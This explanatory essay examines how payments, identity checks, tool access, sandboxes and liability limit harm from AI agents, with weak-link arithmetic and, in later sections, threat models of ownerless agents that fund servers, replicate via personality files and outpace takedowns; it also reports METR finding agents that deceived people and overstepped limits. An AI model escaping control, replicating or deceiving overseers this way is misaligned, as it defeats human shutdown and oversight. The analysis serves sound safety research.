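# How Payments, Identity, Tools, Sandboxes and Liability Limit the Harm Autonomous AI Agents Can Do

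## What an AI agent needs before it can cause harm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software towards a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. A person might ask one to compare flights and book the cheapest, or to find and fix a fault in a program. Most current agents run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which interact only with their users, because agents also interact directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking website. It distinguishes them from traditional programs, which follow fixed instructions, because agents can adapt to a loosely described task.

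*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses a stricter definition. It required an agent to show autonomy, pursue complex goals, interact directly with its environment and handle a range of tasks. In practice, a product had to make at least three tool calls on its own and have write access to a computer, meaning that it could change things there as well as read them. Write access lets an agent cause harm directly, for example by hacking a website, whereas a chatbot usually causes harm when a person acts on its output, such as by running malicious code it wrote.

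A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the software that supplies the control loop and executes the tools. In this loop, the agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and repeats. What it can reach depends on what people have connected to it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model cannot use its skill at writing to people without access to an email system, or its skill at managing cloud accounts without access to those accounts.

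A complement is anything outside the model that an agent needs before its ability can have an effect. Economists use the word for goods that are worth more together, such as printers and ink. If the ability already exists and only the complement is missing, the unused ability is an overhang, which can start to have effects very quickly once the complement arrives.

### Renting a server

Suppose a football club asks an agent to rent a server for its website. The agent needs a tool, either a browser it can operate or an interface for sending commands to a hosting company. It also needs an account and a network connection, which whoever set up its computer may have switched off.

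Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, is a typical place for an AI agent to try to rent computing power. To open an account, AWS asks for an email address, a password and contact details, then a payment method and billing address, then a code sent to a phone. It sometimes also requires a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to block automated programs. The payment step helps check identity because AWS places a small hold on the card and requires the address to match the bank's records. The bank will normally have verified the customer's legal identity, as know-your-customer (KYC) rules require, so AWS gets some of the benefit without repeating the check.

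Partway through, the customer also accepts the AWS customer agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026. In it, customers declare that they can lawfully enter into contracts, and they accept responsibility for everything that happens under the account, whether or not they authorised it. AWS can suspend the account as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably finds a security risk, possible fraud or an unpaid bill.

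The agreement gives a minor as an example of someone who cannot sign. A bright fifteen-year-old could follow every step on the sign-up page but lacks the legal standing and probably a payment card, and greater intelligence would not provide either without deception. An AI agent is in much the same position because, as Chan and colleagues note, AI agents are not legal entities.

Other online services have requirements similar to AWS's. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) follows an imaginary founder who registers a domain, sets up cloud servers and arranges to take payments. It describes every stage as designed for a human with an email address, a card and a phone. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino work for Fewsats, an agent-payments firm, so they have a commercial interest in describing these barriers as a problem, but their description closely matches AWS's instructions.

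Some companies have begun to remove these steps. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts and protects websites, wrote that a coding agent needs "an account, a way to pay, and an API token" (a kind of password for programs) to put software online. On 30 April 2026 it launched a system with the payments company Stripe that supplies all three. The user signs in to Stripe, which vouches for the user's identity. Cloudflare then opens an account, and the agent can buy a domain and deploy its work. A person must still accept Cloudflare's terms. The agent never receives the card number, and by default it can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

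### Five complements

The football club's server involves five complements, which differ in how far they help an agent and how far they hold it back.

| Complement | What it is | What it lets an agent do | How it restrains an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rail | A system that moves money from payer to payee, such as a card network or a blockchain | Buy servers, domains and services | Spending caps, refused payments |
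| Identity | The accounts, credentials and checks that tie an action to someone, including agent identity standards (shared technical methods for proving which agent is acting and for whom) | Sign up, log in, win a counterparty's trust | Sign-up checks, suspensions, traceability |
| Tool API | A software interface through which an agent can act on another system | Send email, run code, change a database | Narrow or revocable permissions |
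| Sandbox | An isolated computing environment meant to limit what a program inside it can reach | Little, beyond a place to run and make cheap mistakes | Blocks access to files, networks and other machines |
| Liability | The legal duty to answer for harm | Little directly, though others may deal more readily with an agent if someone will pay for its errors | Gives people a reason to supervise it |

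Payment rails, identity and tool APIs enable an agent to act and also let others restrict it. AWS, for example, can suspend the account that lets the club's agent run a server. Tool access can also be partial. In an example from Stix and colleagues, an agent might be able to open a social media site and read posts but not publish any. Chan, in *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, expects companies to build such limited, revocable permissions without much prompting, because customers prefer agents they can control.

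Sandboxes and liability fit the definition of a complement less well. To do damage, an agent needs a gap in its sandbox rather than the sandbox itself, and it needs a legally responsible person only where a supplier requires one. Loosening sandbox restrictions or liability rules mostly raises risk. A new payment method or identity system can raise or lower it, because it lets an agent do more but may also make the agent easier to trace and stop.

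### Three cases

Which of these restraints work depends on who, if anyone, is behind the agent. In the first case, a person misuses an agent, for example by directing it to run a scam. In the second, a delegated agent (one acting for a known person or firm, which supplies its accounts and money) makes an error or exceeds its authority. Stix and colleagues cite the example of OpenAI's Operator, which bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The third case is the ownerless agent, which no person or firm controls or pays for, so it has to find its own money and computers to keep running. An agent whose owner has forgotten about it is badly supervised, but it is still a delegated agent if its expenses are charged to the owner's card.

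Stripe's $100 limit works well against a delegated agent that malfunctions and starts buying dozens of domains, which is what Cloudflare had in mind when describing the limit. It does much less against misuse, because the user can raise it and it applies to each provider separately.

Identity checks such as a phone code and a matching billing address will stop an ownerless agent that has no phone or bank account, unless it can borrow, buy or steal them. They don't prevent a delegated agent from deleting the wrong database, because it works inside an account whose owner has already passed those checks.

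A firm that could be sued has good reason to watch the agents it delegates work to. When an agent has no owner, there is no one to sue and there may be no assets to recover. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports two remedies that the scholars Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe: tie each agent to a legally responsible human, or make the agent itself a legal person with assets that can pay a court's judgment. Hadfield and Koh also observe that identity and registration systems for agents are missing. Neither remedy seems likely to work without them. Misuse falls between these two cases, because liability can deter a person who expects investigators to trace the agent back to them, but anonymity weakens that deterrent. Chan and colleagues suspect that a lack of recourse when things go wrong will discourage honest users from using agents but matter much less to motivated criminals.

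### Holding capability fixed

All this leads to a fairly precise question. If an agent's capability stayed fixed and one complement changed, how much would the chance of harm change? Let H be a particular harm, c the agent's capability, k the state of one complement, and r everything else, including who stands behind the agent. The quantity to estimate is

P(H | c, k after, r) − P(H | c, k before, r)

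or, in words, the probability of the harm after the change minus the probability before it, with nothing else different. The binding constraint is the missing or weak complement whose improvement, from the agent's side, would raise that probability most. For a payment rail, improvement means a larger budget or an easier sign-up. For a sandbox it means a hole.

The estimate depends on what the Stripe arrangement is compared with. It adds reach and probably some risk if the agent would otherwise have no account at all, but it probably removes some risk if the user would otherwise paste a card number into the chat window. The estimate is also complicated because a harm usually has more than one route, meaning a complete sequence of steps by which an agent could cause it. For example, blocking card payments changes little if the agent can get the same server with a stolen password.

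On 19 June 2026, Cloudflare removed its sign-up requirement for small deployments by AI agents. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, by Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, describes the sign-up page as a "hard stop" for an agent working in the background with nobody at the keyboard. After the change, an agent could put a program online without a user having to sign up, log in through a browser, click through a dashboard or create a token (Cloudflare, *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments*, 2026). The program disappears after 60 minutes unless a person claims it. Within days, the developer Simon Willison tried the feature with a small web tool built by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the temporary deployment worked as advertised (Willison, *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, 2026).

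On 19 June agents gained access to something new, although the models themselves were no more intelligent than the day before. Nobody in these accounts measured whether harm changed as a result. The effect probably differs between the three cases. A careless delegated agent gains little beyond what its owner's account would have given it. A person who wants to stay anonymous gets an hour of hosting. An ownerless agent gets the same hour, but the service is for small programs and could not hold a large model, so the agent is still far from being able to host itself.

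A competing view is that how soon agents can cause harm depends mainly on their capability, and that complements such as payments and tools matter little. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for AI systems to escape human control: sufficient capability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents lacked the capability, because they consistently failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. That judgement was soon out of date. It was based on agents that could reliably complete some half-hour coding tasks, and by the report's own figures, the length of task agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months. Agents can now handle tasks well over half an hour long.

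Bengio and colleagues wrote that models could not reliably copy themselves to new machines, partly because they could not pass the identity checks that guard cloud computing. They count this as a gap in capability, but it could equally be evidence that the checks work. Which reading is right depends on whether a better model would pass the same checks, and for some checks it clearly would. Chan points out that agents with good image processing could make CAPTCHAs even less effective. Stix and colleagues, who favour limiting what agents can reach, concede that much more advanced systems might persuade people to grant them wider access, or get round the limits in ways no one can yet foresee.

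As agents become more capable, people may also supply the complements they lack. Stix and colleagues expect economic pressure to give agents broader access as they become more useful. Cloudflare's two launches look like an example, since the company built them because so many people were already writing code with agents. On this view, a missing complement only delays harm, though a delay of years can matter a good deal. An agent's surroundings also affect its behaviour even when the model stays the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots, and calls for work on sandboxing and agent identity as well as on the models.

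Whether capability or complements limit harm more may depend on how able the agent is. An agent that cannot run a server gains nothing when a provider lets it rent one, and a rule against opening accounts for agents barely hinders one that can talk a support clerk into opening an account anyway. Between these extremes, if capability is the main limit, harm should rise with each stronger generation of models, and a provider that drops a sign-up check should notice little difference. If complements are the main limit, harm should rise when the provider drops the check, even among agents running on the same models as before.

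## Economic theory: when a missing complement sets the pace

Economists studied a version of this problem long before AI agents existed, when they asked why important inventions can take decades to raise measured productivity. Their usual answer is that an invention is worth little until the things that complement it exist. The standard example is the electric motor.

### Electric motors in old factories

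American factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the gains were slow to appear. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe a pause of about three decades in which manufacturing output per unit of capital and labour grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

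Price explains part of the delay, since electricity became much cheaper in real terms only from about 1914–17. But David and Wright attribute most of it to the factories. Steam-age factories drove their machines through heavy overhead shafts and belts, and owners could rarely justify scrapping a plant that still worked. Owners who did adopt electricity often just added motors to the old shafts, so each motor drove a group of machines. The big gains came when every machine had its own motor. Without shafts to support, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order of the work, and a firm could alter one department without stopping the others.

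Electricity already supplied just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919, so an invention can be very common before it has most of its effect. But the productivity surge of the 1920s can't be clearly credited to one missing complement, because the labor market had changed too. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70% relative to prices, and firms had begun to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. David and Wright think the surge required both electrification and these labor market changes.

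The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg describe most general-purpose technologies (inventions with uses all over the economy) as opening up opportunities rather than offering complete solutions. Trajtenberg and Elhanan Helpman later built a growth model on this idea in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*. In the model, each new general-purpose technology prompts investment in complementary inputs, and it affects the economy only after enough of them exist. Output grows slowly or even falls until then, and growth starts in earnest afterwards.

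Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe a measurement problem they call the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt such a technology spend heavily on things like training and new ways of working, most of which official statistics don't count as output. Measured productivity therefore dips or looks flat while firms prepare, then climbs when the investment pays off.

The factory overhang took about a decade to clear, even in good conditions, because people had to put up new buildings. The complements AI agents lack are mostly software and company policy, which can change much faster. Cloudflare, for example, dropped its sign-up requirement for small deployments in one day.

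### Weak links

The electrification story is about timing. For the size of the effect, the most useful model comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Kremer considers a product that takes n tasks to make. Each task has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that should survive that task on average. Expected output is then

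E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is capital, α sets how strongly output responds to it, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital if nobody makes a mistake. The part in brackets does the work. Because the qualities multiply, one very bad task ruins the product however well people do the rest.

Kremer assumes that mistakes in different tasks are independent and that quantity cannot replace quality within one chain of production. Two mediocre chefs, for example, cannot replace one good chef. An improvement in one task is therefore worth more when the other tasks are already going well. Kremer uses this to explain why firms with excellent staff pay the most to hire more excellent staff.

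Charles Jones, in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, combines these weak links with an opposing effect. Where inputs are complements, a problem at any point in the chain can cut output badly. Where goods can easily replace one another, the most productive sources count for more than their share. In an attempt to cause harm, the steps within a route are complements and the routes are substitutes, so the difficulty depends mostly on the hardest step of the easiest route.

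### The arithmetic of a route

Let pᵢ be the chance that an agent gets through step i of a route. If the steps are independent,

P(route succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The harm is possible if any route succeeds. For m independent routes with success probabilities R₁ to Rₘ,

P(harm) = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…(1 − Rₘ)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a route has five steps. The agent passes four of them with probability 0.9 and the fifth, perhaps an identity check, with probability 0.01. The route then succeeds with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or 0.0066, about one attempt in 150. If the check is relaxed so that the agent passes it with probability 0.9 too, the probability of success rises 90-fold, to 0.59. If the agent instead always passed the other four steps, it would rise only to 0.01.

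Raising one step's pass probability from p to p′ multiplies the probability of completing the whole route by p′/p. Improving a step at 0.9 can therefore multiply it by at most 1.11, while improving a step at 0.01 can multiply it by up to 100. In this model, the binding constraint is the step with the lowest pass probability, at least if all steps are equally easy to improve.

The agent might also have a second, independent route that succeeds with probability 0.2, such as using a stolen password to bypass the identity check.

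| Steps on the first route | First route alone | Either route |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.9, the check at 0.01 | 0.0066 | 0.205 |
| Four at 1, the check at 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.208 |
| Four at 0.9, the check at 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Four at 0.9, the check at 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.672 |

The strict check no longer keeps the harm rare. Making it impossible to pass would lower the total risk only from 0.205 to 0.2, the level the other route allows, so a provider would waste most of the money it spent on this. The check is still useful, because relaxing it would raise the total to 0.67. But it achieves nothing if an attacker has time for only one route and the second is as easy as the first would be without the check.

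The same arithmetic can measure an overhang. Suppose an earlier model passed each of the four ordinary steps with probability 0.5. With the check in place, its route would succeed 0.06% of the time, compared with 0.66% for the newer model at 0.9. Both rates are so low that someone who only counted incidents might not notice the difference. If the check is then removed, so that the probability of passing that step rises to 0.9, the older model's route succeeds 5.6% of the time and the newer model's 59%. Removing the same check is therefore about ten times as dangerous with the newer model.

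This leaves open whether capability or complements matter more. A better model may improve every step at once, and the gains multiply. If an agent's chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on each of the five steps, its overall chance rises from 0.03 to 0.59, about 19-fold, with no change in its surroundings. But greater ability does not help with some steps, such as a check that requires a legal identity the agent can't fake or borrow. If the chance of passing that step is 0.01, the chance of completing the whole route can't exceed 0.01, however able the agent is.

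### When the steps are not independent

Kremer's independence assumption is reasonable for a brake fitter and an upholsterer in a car factory, but much less so for an agent trying to get money and a server, because one asset often helps with several steps. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of opening an account and a 50% chance of making a payment. If these were independent, it would have a 25% chance of doing both. But if the same stolen identity is enough for both steps, and the agent has a 50% chance of obtaining it, the chance of doing both is 50%, so multiplying the two probabilities would understate the risk by half.

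Overlap between routes has the opposite effect. Two independent routes at 0.2 each give a total of 0.36. If both run through the same cloud provider and fail whenever that provider refuses the agent, the total could be as low as 0.2. The provider could also close both routes.

The product is exact, even if the steps are not independent, when each pᵢ is the chance of passing step i *given that the agent has already passed the earlier ones*. But these probabilities are hard to estimate. A test that gives the agent a working account and then asks it to rent a server measures the second step, but the agents that could open an account unaided may not be typical. They may be better at everything, or they may be the ones with stolen credentials. Multiplying estimates from separate tests of each step may therefore give the wrong overall probability.

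### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor brought this line of economics to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing new methods, such as large language models, from developing products that use them and from deciding to adopt those products. In their view, each stage has its own speed limits, and they expect transformative economic and social effects to take decades.

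In a more recent essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the same position with more emphasis on AI's power. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks downstream of it. Some people expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck, while others treat today's institutions as fixed and want the technology to fit around them. They say few people are in the quadrant that takes both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously, and they have founded a research organisation to work from that view.

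Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years and become the bottleneck, so they ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could make testing faster. That is sensible advice for medicine, but it has an awkward implication for safety, because people who find the step holding back a useful technology will try to speed it up or remove it. Companies that want customers' agents to buy things have a strong incentive to remove the checks that block purchases, including checks that also prevent more serious harm.

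The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects faster adoption than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Narayanan and Kapoor cite about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most of these still run on decades-old statistical techniques, which they attribute largely to safety concerns. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by AI Futures, argues that these are the most conservative users and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Doctors, lawyers and programmers took up chatbots without waiting for their institutions, often against company policy. AI Futures also expects superintelligent systems to help remove any remaining bottlenecks.

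The reply seems incomplete as an account of economic growth, because output depends on what many firms do, not only the boldest. It is more persuasive about harm, because a few reckless or malicious users may be enough to cause it.

### How harm differs from adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they explain that their argument about slow diffusion concerns jobs and the economy. They say misuse needs a separate argument, because an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. They argue that the risk from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can withstand attacks and recover.

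A business needs an agent that works reliably, lawfully and at a profit. A travel agency has no use for one that completes one booking in a hundred, since it would have to answer for the other ninety-nine. A fraudster might accept that success rate, much as spammers get by on a tiny rate of reply. Someone who runs the original five-step route 100 times, with a 0.0066 chance of success each time, has a 48% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. Kremer's point that two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one therefore may not apply to attackers, who may need only one of many attempts to succeed. Software makes it easy to repeat those attempts. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino list perfect copying and instant creation among the advantages agents would bring to honest markets, and an attacker would have the same advantages.

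Attackers can also steal a complement they lack. A business without a payment account has to apply for one and get the bank's approval, but a thief needs only somebody else's card number.

Repetition helps less when each failure wastes a lot of work. Kremer has a variant of the model for work done in stages, with Rembrandt's studio as the example. One assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if the rest was good enough. A late mistake wastes more work than an early one. By the same logic, an attacker can retry a sign-up page at the start of a route with almost no effort, while a refusal near the end can waste weeks of preparation. Defenders can also learn from failures. If a provider blocks a payment card after three attempts, an attacker who planned a hundred gains nothing from the other ninety-seven.

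Very large harms may also need many steps, so some of the friction that slows ordinary adoption would slow them too. If an attack takes twenty independent steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole attack has about a 12% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a biological attack. AI might supply missing information, but the attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that people usually learn in a laboratory. They recommend placing defences at those points, such as more careful screening of synthetic biology orders.

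Still, a long route can be unsafe. If the attacker gets three independent tries at each of those twenty steps, the success rate rises to 98%. A step protects people when it is difficult, expensive or risky to repeat, and hard to bypass. Physical steps are more likely to qualify than online ones, because materials cost money and a failed purchase may attract attention.

Nuclear weapons are the best case for relying on a single barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor describe enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck that is "genuinely hard to get around", but enforcement has still taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation. They see no equivalent for AI models, because the methods are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. A policy of keeping capable models out of the wrong hands would depend on one chokepoint, which a cheaper way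 of training models could break, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences. Their argument is about access to models, but a society that relied on a single payment or identity check to contain agents would be exposed in the same way.

How well this applies depends on who, if anyone, controls the agent. A delegated agent already has its owner's account and access, so it may need only one step to cause harm. A criminal using an agent is most like the burglar who needs to succeed only once. An ownerless agent is more like a business, because it has to keep paying for its computers. If it has a 90% chance of covering the bill each month, and the months are independent, it has a 28% chance of lasting a year.

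## Threat models of agents that pay for their own servers

Complements matter most for an agent without an owner, because nobody supplies them. To keep running, it needs a model, a computer, money to pay for both, and a way to survive attempts to shut it down.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, wrote about this danger in November 2024 under the name "rogue replication". For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, with the companies' permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents were plausibly both able and inclined to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any human knowing about it or allowing it. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to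 shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, a period that has now passed.

An agent inside an AI company can use the company's models and computers, so it can skip the payment and identity checks that an outside agent would face. In early 2026, such agents were limited mostly by skill. METR found them much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating opponents than at engineering. They often deceived people or overstepped limits to finish hard tasks, but outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of none that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

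### How an agent comes to have no owner

An agent can become independent even if that isn't its goal. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the academic Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, describes "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down. Somebody might release one on purpose, or an agent doing ordinary work might escape its sandbox and copy itself elsewhere.

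Owners can also die or lose interest. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents that people put on blockchain-based systems to earn money. Some of these systems use sealed hardware, in which an agent can create cryptographic keys that no one else can extract, not even the person who launched it. If that person dies, the agent still controls its money. The paper gives Spore.fun, launched in 2024, as a working example. Its agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to fund themselves and create successors. Some have survived market pressure and others have died out.

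These origins leave an agent with very different resources. An escaped agent may have no money or accounts, so it would face the identity checks that helped to stop earlier models from copying themselves to new machines. An agent released on purpose can start with a funded wallet and a cloud account that its creator opened under a real name. In that case, the creator has already passed the sign-up check that might stop an escaped agent, so the provider would have to check again later or notice that the creator has gone.

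### Four levels of independence

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed model of an agent that pays for its own servers in *Self-Sovereign Agent*. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that can sustain itself by acquiring and spending resources without continuing human involvement. They expect agents to approach self-sovereignty in four steps.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people could stop it |
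|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using a sponsor's accounts and money | End the program or cancel its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, spend it and earn enough to cover its costs | Shut down the server or account it depends on |
| 3. Persistent | Set up copies on new servers and pass on its keys and memory | Remove copies faster than it makes them |
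| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its strategies, tools and code when conditions change | Remove copies faster than it makes them, while it adapts to each countermeasure |

Most of today's delegated agents are at level 1. Level 2 usually involves a cryptocurrency wallet, because controlling a wallet requires the right key, while a bank account requires a legal identity. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that such access could create formidable new ways for agents to cause harm.

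Allen and colleagues think people overstate the importance of the wallet itself. A wallet lets an agent pay without a human approving each transaction, which they call automation, but the agent isn't independent because whoever runs the server can still switch the agent off. They also point out that ordinary payment systems can automate payments.

An agent's money may be easier to block than its wallet. Qu and colleagues say that no one can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level. But according to Allen and colleagues, the new payment systems for agents run overwhelmingly on stablecoins, tokens whose value is tied to the dollar, and the issuers of the two best-known ones can freeze them and have done so over sanctions. An agent could avoid this by holding a currency with no issuer, such as bitcoin, but the value of its savings would swing with the market.

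Qu and colleagues also ask who keeps the profits. Each copy could have its own wallet, all the copies could share one with the developer, or each could pay the developer a kind of tax. They expect the shared and taxed versions to appear first because developers want to be paid. If they are right, many early self-funding agents will earn money for a developer. A developer who can empty the shared wallet still has some control over the agents, and investigators may be able to trace payments to the developer.

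### Breaking even

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue at least covers its costs over some period, such as a week. Qu and colleagues write this as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where R is revenue. The costs are inference (running the model), outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees, and the work wasted on failures and retries. An unreliable agent therefore pays twice for its mistakes, once in lost revenue and again in retries.

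One agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to its builder. The Chinese company MiniMax estimates that running an agent on its M2.5 model costs roughly $1 an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous use. At that price, the blogging agent would have had about $32 left for everything else. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different systems, but it suggests that a small change in prices or earnings could determine whether such an agent can keep running.

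To keep paying for its servers, an agent must also earn more than it spends on average, and have enough savings to get through a run of bad weeks. If its weekly profits vary at random around an average of exactly zero, it will eventually run out of money, however much it has saved.

Qu and colleagues name four obstacles to an agent earning its own income. The first is a lack of evidence. Some benchmarks suggest that agents can earn more than they cost on a range of tasks, but most give the agent one isolated job, so they don't test whether it can find work, get paid and deal with several platforms for months. Second, platforms use identity checks, CAPTCHAs and bans to keep automated accounts out. Third, attackers can trick an agent into sending them its money by hiding instructions in text it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Fourth, a job that pays well this month may pay nothing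 next month, and an agent that rewrites its own strategy after a few bad days may make things worse.

Most existing agents of this kind also depend on a single source of income, typically issuing joke cryptocurrencies called meme coins. One platform can end that income by changing its rules.

Crime could make it easier for an agent to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent told only to keep earning may find that spam or phishing pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. They think good alignment training would make this less likely but not rule it out. So an ownerless agent might cause harm from the start, as a way to pay for its server.

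### Copies and takedowns

A profitable agent on one server is still easy to stop. Level 3 requires it to make copies faster than people remove them, which Qu and colleagues write as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Each λ is a rate per existing copy. If both rates stay constant, the expected number of copies after t days is

N(t) = N(0) × e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown) × t)

Suppose each copy of an agent produces an average of 0.3 new copies a day, while takedowns remove 0.2 per existing copy a day. The population then grows by a net 0.1 per copy per day and doubles in about 7 days (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.1). A hundred copies would become about 2,000 in a month. If the rates were swapped, the population would halve about every 7 days, and a hundred copies would shrink to about five in a month.

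Defenders therefore only need to keep removing copies faster than new ones appear, even if they never find every copy. A provider that removes thousands of copies may make no lasting difference if new ones appear slightly faster.

The formula gives an average, and small populations often do worse than the average suggests. If copying and takedowns happen independently at rates of 0.3 and 0.2 per agent per day, a single agent and all its copies have a two-in-three chance (0.2 divided by 0.3) of eventually dying out, even though the expected number of agents grows. If there are ten agents at the start, the chance that they and all their copies die out is less than 2%. Takedowns are therefore much more effective early than late.

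The two conditions are linked because a new copy needs a server and starting funds, so an agent can't copy itself faster than it can save money. Suppose a new copy costs $50 and each existing copy saves $5 a day, slightly more than the blogging agent's margin above. It can then make at most 0.1 new copies a day. With takedowns at 0.2 a day, the population shrinks even though every copy is profitable. To reach 0.3 new copies a day, each copy would have to save $15 a day. Anything that makes a new account more expensive therefore slows the spread, even if it doesn't stop any agent outright.

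Real growth would also slow as copies competed for the same work and drove down its pay. Takedowns are unlikely to be independent. If every copy buys model access from the same company, that company could stop them all in a day.

### Copying the agent but not the model

People who worry about self-copying AI have mostly pictured a model stealing its own weights, the numbers produced by training. That is hard, partly because the files are so large. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post about the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, describes an easier way. A few text files of about 50 kilobytes describe an OpenClaw agent's character and aims, and distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents. The framework is free to download, and another company hosts the model, so the agent can copy itself without copying any weights.

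Such an agent can copy itself by moving those files to another server and starting the framework there. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, roughly 20 million times the size of those files. The post therefore predicts that agents will need much less ability to copy themselves this way than to steal weights. Many hosts also offer small servers for free, so a new copy may cost far less than the $50 in the example above, at least until it has to pay for its model.

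These agents are vulnerable because they depend heavily on other people's services. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists several ways to stop one: a hosting company can shut down its server, a model provider can refuse its requests, a financial company can cut off its money, and security researchers can exploit flaws in its framework. None of these is certain to work, because the agent can move to another host, model or currency. The post concludes that shutting one down could be anything from simple to very difficult, and would be hardest if the agent used an open model on a network no single company controls.

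It predicts harm on the scale of computer viruses: scams, phishing, spam and stolen computing power. Such harm is well short of catastrophe but can be expensive and persistent. Its example is the malware Emotet. Police from eight countries seized Emotet's servers and made arrests in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

The post's main concern is selection. Agents can edit their own files, so copies will differ, and the ones that are better at spreading will become more common. With thousands of slightly different copies, an agent that is good at avoiding takedowns could emerge without anyone designing it. This argument seems right once there are many copies, but it gives little reason to expect the first few to survive.

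### Where the model comes from

These agents depend on a model that somebody else supplies. A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch for suspicious use and close accounts. It can't do that with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and any number of companies can host the model. If one host refuses an agent, another may accept it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 20 hosts had a 90% chance of spotting and refusing the agent. If their decisions were independent, the agent would still have an 88% chance of finding at least one that served it.

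The threat then depends on how good open models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind their best models could be longer.

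Other measures show a similar lag. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. The gap is wider for hacking, where the leading open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

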